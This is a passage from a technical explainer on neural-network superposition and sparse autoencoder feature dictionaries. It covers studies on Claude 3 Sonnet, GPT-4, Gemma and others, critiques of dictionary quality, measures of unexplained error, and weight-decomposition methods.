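In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model to study how error changes with width (the number of dimensions), then looked for signs of superposition in real models. When the toy network stored only the most common features, the relationship between error and width depended on how common the other features were. When it stored all the features in superposition, the error was roughly proportional to 1/width across a wide range of feature frequencies. Squared overlaps between directions shrink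 at the same rate.

They then analysed four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that converts the model's final state into a score for every token. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1, so doubling the width removes a little under half of this part of the loss.

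This is good evidence that language models store their tokens in superposition, which is expected because a model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions cannot give each token its own dimension. The overlap result is weak evidence of anything more, because random directions would show the same trend. The match in loss is more interesting, but wider models also tend to have more layers and parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute to the loss in ways their toy model leaves out. The results also don't show how models store concepts such as sarcasm or the French Revolution, which don't correspond to single tokens.

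### The residual stream and the neurons

A transformer can have superposition in its residual stream without having it among its neurons. For example, a transformer might have 1,000 dimensions in its residual stream, 4,000 neurons in each MLP block, and 3,000 features to represent. The features must overlap in the stream, but each could have its own neuron in an MLP block, so researchers could interpret the neurons one at a time. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition only if it has fewer neurons than output features.

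The pentagon, the experiment with 400 features and Liu and colleagues' results all concern the residual stream, which is easy to confuse with neurons. A popular account of the research, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, described the 30 dimensions in the 400-feature experiment as 30 neurons. But the toy model applies no nonlinear function to its compressed numbers, so they are like the entries of the residual stream, not neurons.

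The absolute-value network and the proofs about pairs concern neurons, as does another experiment by Elhage and colleagues. They added a ReLU to the compressed layer and gave the network ten features and five neurons. When the features were active half the time or more, each neuron stored one feature and the network did not represent the other five. When they were active less than about 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature. Each neuron belongs to four of those pairs, so one active neuron narrows the feature to four possibilities, and a second identifies it.

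The evidence about neurons in real models is indirect. Elhage and colleagues point out that, as their theory predicts, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. They also found that neurons in the first MLP block of language models are often extremely polysemantic. That block may have to distinguish many rare cases, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

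Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, because a network could have fewer features than neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. In 2026 Cammarata argued that most polysemantic neurons have other causes. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the superposition hypothesis was "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

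The toy experiments also leave out conditions that matter in real training. Some of the same researchers noted in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) that the 2022 networks were trained on unlimited data, so the experiments did not show what happens when networks overfit a limited set of examples.

### Why superposition makes networks harder to read

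With superposition, a network's parts no longer match its concepts one to one. If a neuron helps represent hundreds of features, a label based on its strongest activations describes only some of what it does. Directions become less reliable too. In the pentagon, an activation that points exactly along B may come from A and C, and deleting the B direction also removes part of A and C.

Elhage and colleagues were most concerned about safety, and hoped that researchers could one day rule out dangerous behaviour by listing every feature in a model. In a network with one feature per neuron, researchers could make this list by going through the neurons. With superposition, they don't know which directions to look at or how many there are. Even a complete list would not be enough, because a model that understands people will have features for deception whether or not it deceives anyone. Researchers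 would also need to show that those features play no part in producing the model's own answers.

Superposition can explain why neurons look messy even when a network's concepts are familiar to humans. In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues knew the underlying features were simple because they had made them, yet individual neurons still responded to mixtures of unrelated features. So a confusing neuron is only weak evidence that a network's concepts have no human equivalent.

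The sparsity that makes superposition possible also makes it possible to recover the original features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of storing red, green and blue as three evenly spaced directions in two dimensions. A dark red, with red at one third of full strength and no green or blue, then has the same two coordinates as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so the coordinates alone can't distinguish them. But if we know that every colour uses at most two of the three components, the colour must be dark red, because the salmon pink uses all three.

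Ivanitskiy and colleagues' proofs assume that we already know the feature directions. For a real model, researchers have to work them out from the activations. They also rely on the features being sparse and roughly linear, but some of the curved representations in language models are not.

Elhage and colleagues saw two main ways to deal with superposition, which researchers could combine. One is to train models without it. Penalizing activations achieved this in the toy networks but increased the loss, and they expected a large increase in a language model. Sharkey and colleagues report that many later attempts produced less capable models that still had some superposition. The other is to leave training unchanged and search the trained model for the directions that represent features. Elhage and colleagues expected this search to require a huge amount of computation, using activations from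 billions of tokens to find perhaps a thousand times as many features as there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool researchers have built for it.

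## Feature dictionaries: what they recover from language models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It learns a long list of directions, called a feature dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

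### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

The encoder weights w, the directions d and the constants b and c all come from training, which tries to minimise this loss:

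loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features. Let every b be −0.1, c be zero and λ be 0.2.

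| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −1.1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | −2.1 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The reconstruction is 4.9 times the direction of C, or (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.98, so the loss is 0.99. Giving A a strength of 3 and B a strength of 4 would reproduce the activation perfectly, but the penalty would be 1.40. Training therefore favours using only C. It also favours a strength slightly below 5 for C, since the exact strength of 5 would give a loss of 1.00.

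### How researchers label features

A large dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The basic method is to show the model some passages where a feature is strongly active and some where it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common (Peng, Movva et al., *Position*, 2026).

To score a label, researchers give it to a language model that can't see the feature's activity and ask it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. In a version that takes less compute, they mark some of the words in a passage and ask the model whether the marked words fit the label. Researchers can also test a label against the feature's effects by asking the model which next words the feature should make more likely.

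A label can score well even when it is much too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" scored well because the scoring method mainly checked that the label included the cases where the feature was active. The researchers expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

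### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they considered the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096.

One of the researchers then rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, not just the strongest responses. The team took a score above 8 to mean that a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The difference is large, although it comes from one person's ratings of 162 features and neurons in a very weak model.

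One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded as specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature, the model gave lower probabilities to Arabic characters in Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on the neurons' activations, not their effects on the output, so the feature's matching effect on the output is good evidence that the model uses it.

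In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

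The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest responses were almost all to mentions of the bridge, while some weaker ones were to other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to mentions of the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

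Another feature responded to errors in computer code, such as division by zero. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased its activation, the model reported an error in code that had none. Setting it to a large negative value made the model respond to buggy code with the output the code would have produced without the bug.

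These interventions push features far outside their normal range, so they show what a direction can do but not its usual effect. Removing a feature at its ordinary strength is a better test of that effect. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone right now, and the model must complete "John feels". The two active features whose removal most affected the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

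Templeton and colleagues picked these examples because they were interesting or easy to test. They also had another Claude model label 100 features and 100 neurons chosen at random. The labels predicted activity significantly better for the features than for the neurons.

The dictionaries had features for only some of the concepts the model knew. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. However, the reconstruction can still represent a concept without its own feature through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in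 New York state" would together identify New York City.

About two weeks later, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues used a method called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK replaces the sparsity penalty, which pushes feature strengths toward zero. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained inactive features to reproduce what the active ones missed. Only 7% of the features ended up inactive, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures.

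OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) reported that many of the GPT-4 features were still hard to interpret, because they activated with no clear pattern or sometimes activated for reasons unrelated to their usual concept. OpenAI thought a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. By mid-2024, researchers had found many directions in large models that people could name and test, but had not shown that people could name most of what those models represent.

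Researchers have since improved the design. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs from 2024, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, as state of the art on a standard set of tests. BatchTopK lets some tokens use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns how strong a feature must be before it counts as active. Matryoshka dictionaries, introduced in 2025, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Other researchers train transcoders, which use the activations at one layer to reproduce the output of a later one.

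Much of the critical research uses smaller dictionaries for open models. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

### Features that split and merge

A larger dictionary can split a smaller one's features into several more specific ones, as well as adding new ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

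Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries would summarise it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries approach such a set. A canonical set of features would have to be unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down further.

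Researchers took two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536, and added features from the larger dictionary to the smaller, one at a time. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions because they added information it had been missing. Features that closely resembled existing ones usually made the reconstructions worse because they then included the same information twice.

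Some features in the larger dictionaries combined several from the smaller ones. The sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features, encourages this even when the combination adds no information. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time, but a dictionary could learn nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" lie at right angles and each has a strength of 1, using both gives a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing between them needs a strength of only 1.41.

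Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts often resembled features from smaller dictionaries. But the second autoencoder is also trained to favor sparse descriptions, so its parts may not be fundamental either.

Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. An accurate label for a broad San Francisco feature stays accurate when a larger dictionary divides that feature into eleven. The result is a bigger problem for Elhage and colleagues' hope of listing every feature in a model, because researchers would need to know when the list was complete.

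The sparsity penalty can also cause a feature to stay off in some cases that its label covers, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Because every dog is an animal, training can lower the penalty by including the animal direction in the dog feature and leaving the animal feature off whenever the text mentions a dog. Someone who relied on the animal feature to find text about animals would then miss text about dogs.

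Bricken and colleagues saw a similar gap in their Arabic feature. It did not respond to several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Researchers can catch some of these gaps by looking at all the active features together, and Peng and colleagues note that some newer designs try to reduce absorption. But a feature's label is a less reliable guide to when the feature will be inactive than to what it responds to.

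### Differences between training runs

If a dictionary lists the model's own features, training a second dictionary should produce roughly the same list. Bricken and colleagues made this test harder by training two copies of their one-layer transformer from different random starting weights and making a dictionary for each. They then looked for each feature's closest match in the other dictionary. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. For the Arabic features, the correlation was 0.91.

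This suggests that many of the features don't depend on the particular model or run. But the matches were far from perfect, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several later studies in which dictionaries were highly sensitive to their starting values and settings.

Feature splitting may explain part of the difference. One run could divide base64 into letters and digits, while another divided it by the kind of data it encoded. Both sets of labels could be accurate if the model represents both distinctions. In that case, the features would exist in the model, but the method would partly determine which ones were listed.

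### Features from random networks

A harder objection is that dictionaries give interpretable-looking features even for networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of them with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They then had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary.

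In many cases, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. To check that the test could give a low score, the researchers also replaced a trained model's input with new random numbers every time a token appeared, and the label scores fell to around chance.

The labels for the random networks may well have been correct, because a random network still receives words as input, and a dictionary can find a direction that responds to one of them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features in later layers still mostly responded to one token or a few.

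Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check two years earlier, shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues found that the gap in label scores between trained and random networks narrowed as their models grew.

A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. Features such as the one for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet are stronger evidence. That feature activates on many kinds of mistake that have no word in common, and changing it alters the model's output as expected from its label.

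### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues reversed Heap's test by using ordinary trained language models and making part of the dictionary random. In one version, they kept the directions fixed at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they kept the encoder's weights random and trained the directions and the thresholds for activity. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly, requiring each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions when both have a length of 1.

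The table compares the partly random dictionaries with fully trained ones. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence against feature dictionaries than they appear, because the rest of each dictionary still learned from the model. An encoder can learn to recognise mentions of a bridge even if the direction attached to that feature is random. The limit of 0.8 also leaves a direction considerable room to change. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional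 residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Even so, if learning the directions freely changes the scores so little, we can't use the scores to judge whether the model itself uses those directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend their partly random dictionaries as a baseline for new designs to beat.

They also tested four designs on artificial data built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200, yet its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

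When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three designs 7–9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. This time all four designs explained about 71% of the variation, so reconstruction quality was a poor measure of how many true features a dictionary had found.

The artificial data was probably more crowded than a real model. It had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B used one for every 7 to 29. But TopK recovered the features almost perfectly when they were equally common, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs failed.

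### Looking for unknown concepts

In the comparisons where simpler methods beat dictionaries, researchers had chosen a concept in advance and wanted to detect it or make the model express it. Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries, which they think are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. For instance, a researcher might ask which concepts in a news headline predict that people will click on it.

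Templeton and colleagues used their dictionary in this way when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model replied that it had, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in the conversation. The researchers looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model wrote out the word and added that it couldn't really forget it. They wrote that they might not have thought to look for that concept in advance.

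A dictionary doesn't have to be complete or unique for this kind of search, because researchers can test each candidate they find. But they can find only what the dictionary contains, and the results for both Claude 3 Sonnet and the artificial data suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

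## How much the feature dictionaries leave unexplained

A feature dictionary never reproduces a model's activations exactly. What it misses is the unexplained remainder, and researchers measure this in three main ways:

- Variance explained compares the reconstruction's squared error with how widely the activations spread around their average. If the error is 20% of the spread, the dictionary explains 80% of the variance.
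- Loss recovered is the share of the damage from zeroing the activations that the dictionary's reconstruction avoids.
- Effective compute is the amount of training computation that would produce a model as bad as the one with the dictionary inserted, as a share of what the original model took.

The last two can give very different impressions of the same dictionary. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Inserting a dictionary at one layer raises the loss to 2.4, and setting that layer to zero raises it to 12. Then:

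loss recovered = 1 − (2.4 − 2.0) / (12 − 2.0) = 96%

For effective compute, we also need to know how loss falls as training compute C grows. Researchers usually fit a curve of this form:

loss = E + a / Cᵇ

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute went into training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Let E be 1.7 and b be 0.154, close to the values DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. The original model is then 0.3 above the irreducible loss, and the model with the dictionary is 0.7 above it. The ratio between the two amounts of compute is:

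(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/0.154) ≈ 245

A dictionary that recovers 96% of the loss leaves a model no better than one trained with about 1/250 of the compute. The percentage is high partly because the baseline, zeroing a layer, is a crude ablation. It also doesn't reflect how much compute the last improvements in a strong model take. On the same curve of loss against compute, a 0.4 rise in loss would reduce the effective compute of a weak model, with a loss of 4.5, by a factor of only 2.4.

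Effective compute also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the assumed irreducible loss. Assuming 1.5 instead of 1.7 would make the estimate about 1/45, and assuming 1.8 would make it about 1/1,250.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, complained in 2024 that people outside the field did not realise how much performance models lost when the dictionaries were inserted. He guessed that inserting one at a single layer usually left a model with 10% to 1% of its effective compute, or even less. The best result he knew of was 10%, with OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. Tracing a computation through several layers takes several dictionaries, which could make the loss worse.

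Leo Gao, who had led the work on that dictionary, agreed that effective compute was the better measure and that comparisons with a zeroed layer were misleading. He wanted researchers to also report how well people can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda largely agreed, but pointed out that the right curve is hard to find and said he usually reported the plain change in loss. He guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite a large drop in effective compute.

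A dictionary with an effective compute of 10% hasn't necessarily captured 10% of a model's features. Bushnaq suggested that 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. If so, a dictionary could miss most of what makes a model strong while raising its loss only slightly.

### When one direction dominates

Variance explained can be even more misleading. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. Some dictionaries for smaller models score above 99%, but Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that such scores can come almost entirely from one direction in the activations.

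Many language models produce a few enormous activations, often on the first token of a text, which draw the attention of other tokens. Because of these activations, a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied. If that direction holds 99.9% of the variance and a dictionary reproduces it perfectly, the dictionary could miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.97% of the total.

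Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they compared, dictionaries with 64 active features per token left 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. These dictionaries were small, with four features per dimension, so larger ones might do better.

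The effect varies among published dictionaries. For Google's Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the overall unexplained share. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 set of dictionaries, it is about 99 times the overall share if one includes the enormous activations, but 1.03 times if one filters them out, as its developers did during training. The two shares are also nearly equal for the first Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope.

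The dominant direction also distorts the search for important features. Many different combinations of features can reproduce it, and each training run finds a different one. Removing one of these features does a lot of damage, so they rank near the top by ablation. On average, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features in the GPT-2 dictionaries had no match in a second run. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For Qwen, this also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by about a third.

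Even when measured fairly, variance is a poor guide to what matters to a model's behaviour. The survey describes a 2026 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues built directions from how strongly a model's activations affect its chances of producing each word. A few of these directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. But swapping that part for the matching part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping all the rest did so in only 5%. A dictionary could therefore leave 30% of the variance unexplained without missing anything important, or leave only 5% unexplained and miss most of what a researcher is looking for.

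### Splitting the error into two parts

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether a linear formula could predict a dictionary's error, the part of an activation it leaves unexplained, from the original activation. They used published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear formula for predicting each dictionary's error from the activation. They called the formula's prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. For example, suppose an activation has two entries and a dictionary always drops the second. Given (3, 4), it returns (3, 0), so the error is (0, 4). A linear formula predicts this error perfectly, because it is always the activation's second entry. If the error were instead the product of the two entries, no linear formula could predict it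 exactly.

The formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. Linear formulas predicted more of the variation in the error's squared size, between 70% and 95%. Large and small dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens.

The two parts behaved differently as dictionaries grew. With the number of active features held at about 60, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but their nonlinear error hardly changed in the middle layers. In some other layers it fell slightly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total:

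unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317

Here n is the number of features. By this formula, a dictionary of 16,000 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, one of a million leaves 22%, and one of a billion leaves 19%. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries tested, and a curve that fits existing dictionaries doesn't rule out a better method.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Labels for the nonlinear part's features were also about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are modest but consistent with the effect of dictionary size.

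The nonlinear error hurt the model's performance. When the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. This is one reason researchers who trace computations through dictionary features include error terms for whatever the features miss.

### Concepts the dictionaries haven't learned

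One explanation for the remainder is that the dictionaries are too small. *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, a post about the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a full set of features. They expected finding all the features in every layer to take much more compute than training the model had.

The shrinking linear error fits this explanation, and so do experiments with dictionaries trained on narrower text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, searched a large general corpus for similar text, and continued training an existing dictionary on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The new dictionary had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than one that had continued training on the whole corpus. The model's loss on physics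 text was also lower with the new dictionary inserted than with the other one.

They also tried changing the training objective to pay more attention to rare cases. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a dictionary can do well while failing on a few unusual examples. Their alternative uses this quantity instead:

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

The training objective combines the losses in a batch using a parameter t. When t is close to zero, the result is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the worst loss in the batch. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, it rises from 2 towards 3. Dictionaries trained this way detected more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

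Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the extra features were useful for correcting a classifier that had learned to identify people's professions from their gender, because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. They removed the features most responsible for this. Accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst was 12.5% higher with the specialised dictionary than with a general one. However, they chose which features to remove using examples of male nurses and female professors, and anyone who has such examples could also retrain the classifier on them.

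In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers. On such text, these dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in Gemma 2 models than general dictionaries of similar size. In a comparison of features, the medical dictionaries had some for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while the general dictionary's included some for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". Some of the gain may come from the format, since nearly all the examples were exam questions.

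The error that remained was smaller and harder to predict with a linear formula. We would expect this if extra capacity lets a dictionary learn missing features but does little to reduce the nonlinear part of the error. The results don't establish O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs, because nobody has a complete list of a model's medical concepts to check against.

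Chess provides such a list. In a 2024 study that the survey describes, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned chess from records of games. They scored how well the dictionaries' features could reconstruct the board, where 1 is perfect, and the best dictionary scored 0.85. When they looked for a single feature to match each property of the board, the best score was 0.48. Linear probes scored 0.98 in both comparisons. The missing properties had a linear form that a dictionary could in principle have learned, so the shape of the representation can't be the main problem in this case.

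### The wrong shape, or noise

A second explanation is that some of what a model represents does not fit the method. A dictionary can approximate a curve, such as the circle in which a model arranges the weekdays, only by covering it with many straight directions. Larger dictionaries can do this more finely, so according to the survey, curvature alone does not mean the error has a permanent floor, but it could slow improvement and use up features that might otherwise have represented rare concepts.

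The nonlinear error that persists as dictionaries grow is the best evidence for this explanation. But "nonlinear" describes how the error relates to the activation, not the shape of the concepts. A dictionary with all the right directions could still make nonlinear errors if its encoder estimated their strengths badly. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be the main cause.

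Dictionaries for the preceding layer and for the attention and MLP outputs worked better, predicting up to about 10% of the total error. Some of the error at one layer may therefore be structure that is easier to see elsewhere in the model.

The third explanation is noise. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain an unstructured component, which no short list of features could describe. To check this, they trained dictionaries on random numbers. By the survey's figures, doubling the size of a dictionary reduced the error by about 3% on random numbers and 16% on activations from GPT-2 small. A dictionary trained on a mixture of features and noise would therefore improve quickly at first and then level off, as real dictionaries do.

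This is still possible even though a linear formula can predict much of the error. In the example with two entries, the formula would work equally well if the second entry were random. It locates the missing part within the activation but doesn't show whether that part means anything.

The effect on loss is better evidence against noise, since restoring something the model does not use would not improve its predictions. It is not conclusive, because a model may depend on the usual level of an activation that carries no information about the text. In an earlier experiment, Gurnee found that dictionary errors did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference between dictionary errors and changes made in the direction from one real activation to another. The errors therefore seem to lie in directions that the model normally uses, which would be surprising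 if they were mostly noise.

Missing features are the best-supported explanation for what the dictionaries leave out. Researchers have found some by training dictionaries on narrower text and by comparing dictionary features with the known state of a chessboard. Missing features probably don't explain all of the error, because the nonlinear part persists in dictionaries of very different sizes. Nobody has measured how much of the nonlinear part is structure whose shape the dictionaries can't capture and how much is noise.

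### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers have responded by breaking up the model's weights, which help carry out the computation, instead of its activations. Bushnaq and others introduced two versions of this approach in 2025 and tested them mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a third version to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

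The method rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. If v is (0.6, 0.8), u is (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), the piece measures 5 and outputs (5, 0). Training favours pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed at each token. A second network learns to predict which ones are needed.

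The model should also give the same output if someone switches off any combination of the other pieces, fully or partly. To enforce this, the training program searches for the combinations that change the output most. Without this requirement, the method could create, for each training example, a separate piece that just reproduced the model's answer. Each piece would work on its own, but leaving some of the others on would change the output.

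The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 at each token. Many had an identifiable role, such as responding to "it" or to the first character of an emoticon. An AI judge found the pieces about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders. The pieces also didn't split as dictionary features do. When the researchers allowed eight times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

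The table shows how well the model performed with different pieces switched on. For each combination, the researchers measured effective compute by finding the point in the model's own training when it had the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
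| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With every piece on, the model is almost the original, so the 82% is not comparable to a result for a feature dictionary. The lower figures are closer to what a sparse explanation achieves. They are similar to the 10% for GPT-4's dictionary, and that similarity is impressive because this method replaced all 24 weight matrices in the layers, while the dictionary replaced one layer. But GPT-4 is a far stronger model, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

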